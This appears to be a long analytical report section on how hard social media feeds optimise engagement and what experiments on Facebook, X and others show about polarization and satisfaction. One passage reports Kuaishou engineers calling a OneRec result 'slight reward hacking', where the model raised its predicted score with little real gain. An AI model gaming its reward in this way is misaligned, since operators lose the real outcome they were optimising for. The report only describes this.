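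That calculation favours the sceptics too much, because a click depends partly on luck and mood, which no ranking could predict. Suppose a user replies to 1 per cent of posts. With the same accuracy, showing the highest-scoring of 300 posts would raise the rate to about 4.5 per cent. The user would still not reply to about 95 in 100 of the posts shown, but would reply more than four times as often as before. Narayanan makes the same point when he calls recommenders imprecise for individuals but accurate in the aggregate.

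A platform can measure the overall movement by showing some randomly chosen posts and comparing how people respond to them with how they respond to ranked ones. *KuaiRand* (2022), a public dataset from Kuaishou, allows this comparison because it records responses to randomly chosen videos. This comparison is probably the best single test of optimisation pressure, because the result already reflects prediction errors and filters and does not depend on any estimate of harm.

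Some of the selection comes from filters that have nothing to do with engagement. X (2026) lists what its system removes before scoring, including duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from muted accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the August code, adds that X drops anything more than 48 hours old. If such filters removed 15 posts in every 16, they would account for four bits of the raw count. Engineers could find the true figure by logging how many posts remain after each filter.

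X also adjusts its ranking after scoring posts. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author by increasing amounts, to as little as a quarter of their original value, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It then spreads similar posts apart and lifts some posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth place. Comparing the average score of the finished feed with that of the top-scoring posts would show how much engagement X gives up.

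**Short horizons.** X's score, like Facebook's in 2018, is a weighted sum of predicted responses, with no term for how a post might change the user by next month. Kuaishou checks a seven-day measure of retention in its tests, but it trains OneRec on predicted responses to individual videos. One could measure a system's horizon as the longest delay after which an outcome still affects what it recommends. This matters for Russell's worry that algorithms make people more predictable, because a system can learn to do that as a strategy only if its training rewards it for their later behaviour.

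A feed can only choose from posts that people have already made, so it cannot show anything that scores higher than the best of them on its own measure. In the normal model, the top score is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean among 1,500 posts and 6.1 among a billion, so having more than 600,000 times as many posts less than doubles that distance.

OneRec's engineers tested how predicted engagement changes with the number of candidates:

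| Candidates generated | Predicted long views | Predicted likes | Predicted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.8% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 64 | 49.3% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 512 | 53.5% | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| 1,024 | 54.4% | 4.5% | 8.9% |

They settled on 512 because they judged the further gains too small to justify the extra computation. The rise in long views was levelling off, but predicted comments rose by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points with every doubling, including the last, so the fixed stock was not yet limiting comments much. These are predictions by Kuaishou's own model, and actual comments may have risen less.

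Operators also add guardrails, though not every guardrail makes a system optimise less hard. In the August code, X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Antipov notes X's clarification that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The penalty for reports therefore typically cancels less than half of what likes contribute. It is part of the proxy, and it changes what the feed optimises for more than how hard it optimises.

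Kuaishou's engineers found that OneRec, without extra filtering, showed many more videos from content farms, which recycle and clip other people's material. They cut the scores of these videos whenever their share went above a set limit. Exposure to them fell by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and time in the app held steady. Engineers can measure how much a guardrail weakens optimisation by switching it off for a small group of users and seeing how much engagement rises. By that test, this one hardly weakened it, even if it improved the feed. Facebook's first "bad for the world" model weakened optimisation more, since people opened the app less often.

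### The slower optimisers around the ranker

Companies also optimise the ranking system itself, mainly through A/B tests, which give a random group of users a changed version and compare them with everyone else. Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5 per cent of traffic. At that scale it treats a 0.1 per cent change in time spent in the app as statistically significant. OneRec with its scoring step raised time spent by 0.54 per cent on the main app and 1.24 per cent on a lighter version. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that a new method of finding candidates improved nine measures on a Kuaishou feed by 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

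Such small gains add up because companies keep the changes that do well in tests. A hundred changes a year, each worth 0.1 per cent, would compound to 10.5 per cent in one year and 65 per cent in five. The real total would be smaller, because the effects of changes overlap and some changes did well only by chance. A company could measure the true total by keeping a small group of users on an old version for several years.

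A/B tests also shape notifications, autoplay and the rest of the app. An experiment that changes only the order of posts leaves those features unchanged for both groups, so it cannot measure the full effect of years of testing.

Narayanan points out that a company usually cannot wait six months for an A/B test result, and that no such test can detect a harm that falls equally on both groups, such as damage to democracy. Selection through A/B tests therefore acts fairly strongly on effects that appear within a week and differ between users, and hardly at all on other effects.

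Sometimes a company changes the metric as well. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, and Kuaishou made a closely similar change with OneRec. When OneRec's engineers rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view a video, watch time rose by about 6 per cent compared with the old system, but the number of videos viewed fell by about 14 per cent. They then trained it on a combined score covering several kinds of response, which raised both figures slightly.

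X adjusts its weights often. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows the releases, records that X changed the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, in four steps.

Changing the metric helps the company optimise its own goal better and reduces the pressure on any one flawed proxy. That should make a Goodhart decline in that goal less likely. Society's goals benefit only if someone measures them and the company is willing to act on the result.

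The people who post are optimising too. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that they learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. They have good reason to learn this, because an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one on TikTok, and 40 times on YouTube, according to figures Narayanan cites.

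Two weeks after X released its code, Houghton (2026) explained to musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* how video, reply chains and link penalties would affect their promotion. Mick reads each release with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and warns that posts written to attract replies may now lose the points those replies would earn. X had introduced labels for such posts in November, so the company and its creators were adapting to each other.

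Creators get very noisy feedback. Narayanan describes a 2016 study whose best model explained no more than half of the variation in retweets, and did barely better than a model that ignored what the tweets said. A creator therefore can't learn much from one success. But a population of creators can change without anyone understanding why, if people copy popular formats and those who get no audience give up. Videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after it lifted its length limit, perhaps because viewers finish short videos and TikTok ranks videos higher when viewers finish them.

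Researchers could measure this adaptation by comparing what people post before and after a known change in the weights. Experiments on individual users' feeds miss it because the treatment and control groups see posts from the same pool, which has already adapted. Clementson concludes that mixed findings on short-term persuasion are compatible with serious risks to the whole supply of information. Those findings are equally compatible with no such risk, so Clementson's argument needs separate evidence that the risk exists.

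### Is the whole platform a strong optimiser?

Those who see feeds as powerful optimisers stress their reach and their range of possible actions. A large platform chooses what to show each of its billions of users many times a day, and earns more if they keep coming back for years. Only a few companies can build such systems, and outsiders would struggle to notice early signs of manipulation.

A recommender may not need a complex ranking model to cause harm. In *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, DialecticEel (2022) imagines a post so convincing that every reader gives all their money to a company. A very simple recommender could find the post and show it to everyone, and creators have an incentive to try to write it. The harm would depend on how potent the content was and how long people spent with it, not on the model's complexity.

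One commenter objected that this leaves out the hard part, which is finding or creating such a post. The commenter thought that would almost certainly take a complex model, perhaps working afresh for each susceptible person. DialecticEel had compared A/B tests to clinical trials, which use simple statistics to great effect, and the commenter replied that trials are only a tiny part of developing a treatment. Another commenter agreed with DialecticEel about the harm but expected much worse from a recommender far smarter than its viewers.

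Narayanan gives reasons to think recommender systems are crude. They look for patterns in records of behaviour, lack common sense, and incorporate few human insights about what makes a good recommendation. He thinks engineers have very little control over the effects, because they can adjust only a handful of weights in an extraordinarily complex system.

Reach should not count as optimisation pressure. Showing mildly selected posts to three billion people may do a lot of harm in total, but it does not push any one person's feed further towards the extreme. Reach adds pressure only indirectly, by supplying more data for predictions and larger rewards for creators.

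The platform as a whole is probably a strong optimiser for whatever gets a quick response from many people, such as a format, an opening line or a tone, because millions of creators try different posts and see within hours how well they rank. It is a weak optimiser for anything that would require leading one person through a planned sequence of posts over months, because neither creators nor engineers get usable feedback on that. It is therefore fair to call feeds weak optimisers when the concern is manipulation of individuals, but doubtful when the concern is their influence on what people post.

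### Recommenders that generate

Newer systems weaken some of these limits. OneRec replaces the usual series of filters and rankers with one large model, at 10.6 per cent of the running cost. By mid-2025 it handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. In the older design, a crude early stage could discard posts that a later stage would have ranked highly. A single model trained towards a single score wastes less of its selection this way, so the same number of bits of selection should optimise the score more strongly.

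OneRec recommends a video by generating a three-part code that stands for it. Each part has 8,192 options, so there are about 550 billion possible codes, far more than there are videos. When the engineers first applied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, more than half of the codes OneRec produced matched no video. They raised the share of valid codes to 95 per cent by also rewarding the model for producing valid ones. Such a system can still recommend only from a fixed stock of posts, however many codes it searches.

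Optimising the score harder did not always bring Kuaishou much more of what it wanted. In one comparison, training the model on its own latest outputs instead of an earlier version's raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6 per cent but time in the app by only 0.04 per cent. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward and called the result "slight reward hacking". In this report's terms it was a shortfall, because time in the app still rose.

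Kuaishou has also begun to generate some of what it recommends. *OneBar* (2026) describes a model that writes the search suggestions shown under a video, based on what the user is watching. In a large A/B test, the model increased clicks and orders and reduced the share of poor suggestions. Each suggestion is only a line of text, but the model isn't limited to choosing from a fixed set.

With AI-made posts and videos, creators and platforms could optimise the content itself as well as its ranking. A creator who used AI to draft a thousand versions of a video, and could tell which would do best, would add about 10 bits of selection before the feed ranked anything. A platform that did the same for each user would also no longer need a video that suits many people. The added pressure would depend on how well they could predict which draft would do best. Engineers train these predictions on posts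 that people have already seen, so they may be least reliable for the most unusual drafts. A platform could measure the change by randomly giving some users made-to-order videos and others the best existing ones, then comparing how long they watched.

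## Reading the measured effects of feed ranking

Researchers measure how engagement ranking affects people by giving some users a different feed and comparing them with users who keep the usual one. Much of the apparent conflict between published results can be explained by differences in which feeds the studies compared, how long they ran, and whether they measured the goal itself or an outcome further removed from it.

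Most researchers compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. This tests whether ranking does better or worse than very little optimisation. Others replace the platform's ranking with one of their own, which tests whether a better feed is possible. The platform's ranking could do worse than a well-designed alternative and still do better than a chronological feed.

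A study's length matters because a reaction to a post may fade by the next day, while a change in habits or opinions may take months to appear.

A study gives direct evidence about the gap between proxy and goal if it measures something that engagement is a proxy for, such as whether people want the posts they see. Measured effects on political attitudes are only indirect evidence.

Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. On a bell curve, a person in the middle who rises by 0.03 standard deviations passes about 1 per cent of the others, and one who rises by 0.12 passes about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval around an estimate is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

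### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to switch randomly chosen, consenting users of both platforms to chronological feeds. They measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change. People engaged less with the new feeds and saw a substantially different mix of political content. On Facebook, the algorithmic feed had more uncivil language and drew on less moderate sources. But the researchers detected no effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes.

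Critics later questioned what Guess and colleagues had compared. At the start of November 2020, while the experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed to push down untrustworthy election news, according to Courthouse News. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a team led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst showed that these changes reduced misinformation among users who had kept the algorithmic feed, and estimated that views of misinformation fell by 24 per cent or more. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed, and a reader could easily have attributed that difference to Facebook's everyday ranking.

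Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that an editor at the journal *Science* said no correction was warranted but that "we care about people citing this paper" with another election coming. Meta said it had been open with researchers about its actions. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

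Bagchi's evidence concerns exposure to misinformation, so it does not overturn the finding on polarization. But for part of the experiment, Meta had deliberately made the algorithmic feed safer, which would tend to hide any harm that the usual ranking does.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithmic feed, but putting people on one may have a different effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both changes, without the company's involvement, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About 76 per cent had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the assignment turned the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

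Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

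Turning the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02, again in a conservative direction. The interval, about −0.03 to 0.06, rules out an equal and opposite shift.

The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed posts by political activists 27 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58 per cent less often. People new to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would be 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off would therefore still see posts from accounts it led them to follow.

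Another possible explanation is that people who make the effort to choose the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

If an algorithm's effect persists in this way, Guess and colleagues could have missed an effect on opinions. The same argument does not work for affective polarization. On X, turning the algorithm on changed an index of partisanship and affective polarization by −0.004 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off produced a detectable change over seven weeks.

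Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarized. Giving up Facebook removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, which fits their explanation. But it also removes friends' arguments, groups and everything else on the site, so the experiment does not show that ranking caused the change.

People will disagree about whether the shift in opinion is a harm, depending on their politics. It is also unclear whether the shift is a Goodhart effect. X may have promoted conservative posts because they attracted engagement, which would make the shift a side effect of optimising for a proxy. But Gauthier and colleagues note that such results depend on the platform owner's preferences, and if the owner wanted those posts to spread, promoting them served his actual goal.

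### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared the feed rankings used by Facebook, X and Reddit with five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition among researchers. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 US users saw on these platforms between September 2024 and February 2025.

Two of the alternatives reordered posts and comments. One moved up those that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, which the researchers call "bridging". The other did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value. The last added news from 95 reliable outlets,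 up to 15 per cent of the feed.

On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (0.003 to 0.051). Trust in other people in general also rose slightly, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

They compare the fall in polarization to a reversal of about two and a half years of the US trend. The comparison uses only one part of the index, the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but the interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a very slight rise, so the true figure could be anywhere from about five years to no reversal at all.

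Even the result for the whole index is fragile. The team had named ten primary outcomes in advance, and a finding this strong on any given one would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. A strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require 0.5 per cent. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had also found a fall of 2.1 degrees after ten days of demoting hostile political posts on X. Earlier experiments with Meta that limited reshares or demoted like-minded sources had found no effect on polarization, so it may matter which posts a new ranking removes or adds.

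Users' reports of experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something that affected them badly, worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.062). This result would remain significant under the strict correction. The decline came mainly from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The ranking that raised bridging posts and lowered hostile ones reduced polarization by 0.042 with no significant loss on this measure, so reducing polarization did not always conflict with preserving users' experience.

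The effect on time spent is more directly relevant to what platforms want. Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X (0.17 to 0.47). They present these as averages for all five rankings, but their supplement lists almost identical figures for the two bridging rankings alone. The ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties cut time on X by 0.51 minutes, and a simple average of the five estimates for X is only about 0.13. It is therefore safer to attribute the increase on X to the two bridging rankings than to all five. The increase is about a tenth of the three minutes a day that participants spent on X, which suggests that X's own ranking was not keeping people on the platform for as long as it could have.

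Those three minutes also show how small the treatment was. Participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension worked, and the researchers could not change what people saw on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed between groups.

### Whether people want what the feed shows them

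Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer to measuring the proxy gap by asking 806 Twitter users in February 2023 whether they wanted to see particular tweets. Each person judged the top ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline and the ten latest from accounts they followed, mixed together in random order. Overall, people preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones, which were hardly ranked at all, by 0.06 standard deviations (about 0.01 to 0.11). Among political tweets, they liked the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 (about 0.05 to 0.31), and those tweets left them feeling worse about the other side. About a quarter of the tweets appeared in both timelines, so all these differences are smaller than they would be between two feeds with no tweets in common.

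Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead used people's values as the standard in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI described. In September and October 2024, participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model labelled the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The researchers then worked out which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

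They compared the rankings of values using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. People's own values had a correlation of 0.302 (0.284 to 0.320) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 (−0.169 to −0.132) with the values the algorithm amplified. The correlation with amplified values was more negative for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), for whom it was slightly positive in a second study.

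Replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way, probably because some were arguing. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and the August 2026 code still gave it ten times the weight. If the algorithm responds to arguments by showing users more posts to argue with, replies are a poor proxy for what users value. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their records of participants' own likes, reposts and replies cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

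The headline correlation also doesn't measure how much the algorithm changed the feed. An algorithm that barely changed the mix of values in a feed could produce the same −0.150 as one that transformed it. And people sometimes want to see posts whose values they reject. For example, a Democrat might follow a Republican senator to find out what Republicans are planning.

News coverage went further than the evidence. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) uses "ragebait" in its headline, although the researchers measured values, not anger. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Engadget's coverage, adds that X has since changed its algorithm. It cites Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that recommendations of ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. X had not formally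 responded. If Bier is right, the study describes a feed that X no longer runs, but less ragebait would not necessarily bring the feed closer to people's values.

An earlier audit of X, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), had results that partly favoured the algorithm. It followed 243 users for three weeks in late 2023. After a week of normal use, each person spent one week on the algorithmic feed and one on the chronological feed, in random order. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 42 (most partisan), news sources were 1.2 points more extreme in the chronological week (0.5 to 1.9), and they also agreed more with the user's own politics. The researchers had expected the opposite on both measures. The reliability of the news did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

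These results cover only posts that link to news sites, which made up less than 1 per cent of what people saw in the algorithmic week and about 3 per cent in the chronological week. They are therefore compatible with the finding by Gauthier and colleagues that the algorithm replaced news organisations with activists, since a feed can contain both milder news and more partisan politics.

Wang and colleagues also recorded a shortfall in satisfaction relative to engagement. People loaded about 700 more tweets in the algorithmic week than in the chronological week, a large increase compared with their average of 1,300 in the week of normal use. Yet they rated their experience at 3.21 out of 5 with the algorithm and 3.23 without it. With so few users, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. The rating was highest, at 3.38, in the week of normal use, when 43 per cent of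 people saw tweets from both feeds. People may like having the choice, or they may just have been growing tired of the study.

Other audits have reached mixed conclusions about partisan content. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, disputes an article's claim that Facebook's ranking increased political segregation during the 2020 election, arguing that it did not do so overall. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests with automated accounts over 27 weeks. The accounts met asymmetrical amounts of partisan content depending on whether they started with Republican or Democratic videos. Such tests can establish what a feed shows but not how it affects people, because automated accounts have no opinions to change or wishes to satisfy.

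### The effects side by side

The table shows the effect of the platform's own ranking on each outcome, compared with the alternative. A positive number means the platform's ranking increased the outcome. Effects are in standard deviations unless the table gives another unit, and intervals marked "about" are estimates from published p-values.

| Study | Alternative and length | Outcome | Effect of platform's ranking (95% interval) | Evidence on the proxy gap |
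|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological, up to 3 months | Affective polarization | No significant difference | Indirect |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switched on | Chronological, 7 weeks | Conservative opinions | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | Indirect |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switched on | Chronological, 7 weeks | Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (about −0.04 to 0.03) | Indirect |
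| Gauthier and colleagues, switched off | Chronological, 7 weeks | Conservative opinions | −0.02 (about −0.06 to 0.03) | Indirect |
| Stray and colleagues | Five designed rankings, up to 6 months | Affective polarization | +0.027 (0.003 to 0.051) | Indirect |
| Stray and colleagues | Five designed rankings, up to 6 months | Well-being | +0.003 (−0.034 to 0.040) | Indirect |
| Stray and colleagues | Five designed rankings, up to 6 months | Good experiences on the platforms | +0.038 (0.014 to 0.062) | Direct (users' goal) |
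| Stray and colleagues | Two bridging rankings, up to 6 months | Time on X | −0.32 minutes a day (−0.47 to −0.17) | Direct (platform's goal) |
| Milli and colleagues | Chronological, single sitting | Wanting such tweets, all topics | +0.06 (about 0.01 to 0.11) | Direct (users' goal) |
| Milli and colleagues | Chronological, single sitting | Wanting such tweets, politics | −0.18 (about −0.31 to −0.05) | Direct (users' goal) |
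| Epstein and colleagues | Posts from followed accounts, single snapshot | Match between amplified values and users' own | Correlation of −0.150 (−0.169 to −0.132) | Direct, if users' stated values are the goal |
| Wang and colleagues | Chronological, 1 week each | Satisfaction with X | −0.02 points out of 5, not significant | Direct (users' goal) |

Effects on the common scale are only partly comparable. Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to tweets they had just read, while Stray and colleagues measured feelings about whole political parties, and those feelings change much more slowly. An effect of 0.18 on reactions to tweets is therefore not six or seven times as important as an effect of 0.027 on feelings about parties.

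The intervals matter as much as the estimates. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization, and Stray and colleagues found a small one. But the interval for Gauthier and colleagues' result includes an effect of 0.027, so both experiments could be right even if they had measured the same thing.

### Effects that these experiments would miss

None of these experiments could detect how creators adapt to the ranking, because that adaptation had already changed the posts available to both groups. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the Facebook and Instagram experiment, and it applies equally to the others. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for everyone would reduce polarization more than they measured, partly because politicians and journalists would adapt. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

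Effects can also reach the comparison group through other people. Suppose a ranked feed makes a user more polarized by an amount a, and each person also picks up a fraction b of any change in the average polarization of those around them. An experiment that changes a few scattered users' feeds will measure only a. If everyone's feed changed, the average would rise by a, then by a further ab as people influenced one another, then by ab², and so on, for a total of a/(1 − b). If b were one half, the full effect would be twice the measured one, so 0.027 would become 0.054. If a is zero, the total is also zero, so this kind of spillover cannot be hidden behind a true zero. A change in what people post could be, because it might affect both groups equally even if the order of posts had no effect.

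Effects that take years to appear are even harder to measure. The longest of these experiments lasted six months, and most participants had used ranked feeds for years before it began. Any effects of that earlier use are present in both groups, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Even the chronological feed partly reflects past ranking, because people found many of the accounts they follow through the algorithm.

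Twitter once had the means to run a much longer test. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud and colleagues, describes an experiment by Huszár and colleagues that used a group of nearly two million users whom the company had kept off its recommender for years. The researchers measured how much the algorithm amplified political tweets, not how the users' attitudes or satisfaction had changed. A survey of such a group would come closer to a long-run test than anything in the table, though its members would still have been reading posts written to suit other users' ranked feeds.

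Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If ranking lowered the well-being of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. The experiment by Stray and colleagues, with more than 9,000 participants, could not have detected a change that small.

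## Deciding whether small effects count against the thesis

Two people can both accept the Goodhart thesis and still expect very different results from an experiment on feeds, because they disagree about how soon the harm begins. Three hypotheses cover most of the positions in the dispute:

- A: Optimising a proxy does large harm at any pressure, so feeds should already be doing large harm.
- B: The harm is small at the pressure feeds apply now, but it grows as the pressure rises.
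- C: The harm stays small however hard anyone optimises.

A and B are both versions of the thesis, and C denies it. "Small" needs a limit set before the results are known, such as an average effect of less than 0.1 standard deviations after several months. In experiments so far, the effects of ranking on polarization and well-being have been well below that.

### How far a small effect should change someone's mind

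Bayes' theorem determines how much a result should change someone's confidence in each hypothesis. The new probability is the probability they gave the hypothesis beforehand, multiplied by the chance of the result if that hypothesis were true, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 1/3 for each hypothesis. They put the chance that experiments would find small harms at 0.1 if A were true, 0.8 if B were true and 0.9 if C were true. B gets a slightly lower figure than C because a harm that grows with pressure might already have become large. Multiplying each chance by 1/3 gives 0.033, 0.267 and 0.300, which add up to 0.6. Dividing each by 0.6 gives new probabilities of about 0.06 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.50 for C.

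Finding small harms therefore nearly rules out A but hardly helps anyone choose between B and C. The probability of the thesis (A or B) falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Someone who holds B can fairly reply that they expected small harms, but they can't count the finding as support, because C predicts it slightly better. The probability of B rises from 0.33 to 0.44 only because B and C share the probability that A loses.

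The finding does count against anyone who expected large harms, and some people did. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues write in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that public intellectuals and journalists often make sweeping claims about false content online that much of the evidence contradicts. They list the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarization as a common misperception.

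Other starting numbers give different answers:

| Change to the example | A after | B after | C after | A or B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Feeds are strong optimisers, so B gives small harms a chance of only 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.31 |
| Experiments often miss large harms, so A gives small measured effects a chance of 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
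| Prior mostly on A (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| Prior hardly on A (0.05, 0.475, 0.475) | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 → 0.47 |

Small effects count most against the thesis if feeds are strong optimisers. Anyone who agreed with Vendrov and Nixon that feeds are among the most powerful optimisation processes in the world should have expected B to produce visible harm by now. Only someone with independent grounds for thinking the optimisation pressure is weak can keep the figure of 0.8.

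A person who began by believing mostly in A ends up believing mostly in B. Bayes' theorem requires this shift, provided the person also admits that the thesis as a whole has become less likely. To others, the shift looks like changing the claim to avoid refutation.

More experiments of the same kind would not quickly settle the choice between B and C. Each finding of small harm multiplies the odds of B against C by 0.8/0.9, so it would take six independent findings to make C twice as likely as B. The existing experiments are not independent, because none of them could detect certain effects, such as a change in what creators post.

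### Other explanations for a small effect

The calculation assumes that a small measured effect reflects how proxies behave. Several other things could have produced it, and most of them would have other effects that researchers can check for.

Engagement may track what users value fairly well, which would favour C. If so, people should use a feed less when the ranking is removed, and the posts they say they want should be much the same as the posts they engage with. The first prediction holds up well. In an experiment described in Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), two million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok received randomly chosen posts while six million kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, the random feed cut time spent on the platform by 35 per cent. But time spent is itself a measure of engagement, so this shows that the algorithm is good at raising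 the proxy and leaves open how much users valued the extra time.

The evidence fits the second prediction less well. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. Feeds built on their stated preferences differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, choosing the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had judged. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ten that Twitter's algorithm had chosen.

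But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the simulated feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. A proxy closer to what users say they want might therefore do little for society's goals.

Engagement may also have diverged from the goal until companies fixed their rankings, as Facebook did when it cut the weight on reshares. In that case, harm should have been larger before the fixes and should return for users who get the old version. A company could check this by keeping a small group of users on an old ranking. If that group suffered more harm than other users, the result would favour B, but it would also show that companies can correct a proxy at this level of optimisation pressure.

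Researchers may also have measured something other than the goal. If so, effects should be clearer on outcomes close to what users want from a feed than on distant ones such as political attitudes. Some evidence fits this. Milli and colleagues found that engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, while Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarization. But a momentary feeling is also easier to change than a settled attitude, so this difference does not prove that effects look small because researchers measured the wrong outcomes.

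#### Short or slight contrasts

Many experiments compare conditions that differ only briefly, or only for scattered individuals. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, applies this point to the claim that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health. The claim is about a whole generation joining social media and staying for years, whereas in trials researchers typically ask a few existing users to quit for several weeks while their friends keep using it.

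*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares such trials to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would lose very little of the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them very little.

Scale can matter as much as time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook let US users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The direct effect was 60,000 extra votes, and another 280,000 came through those users' friends. Measuring only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

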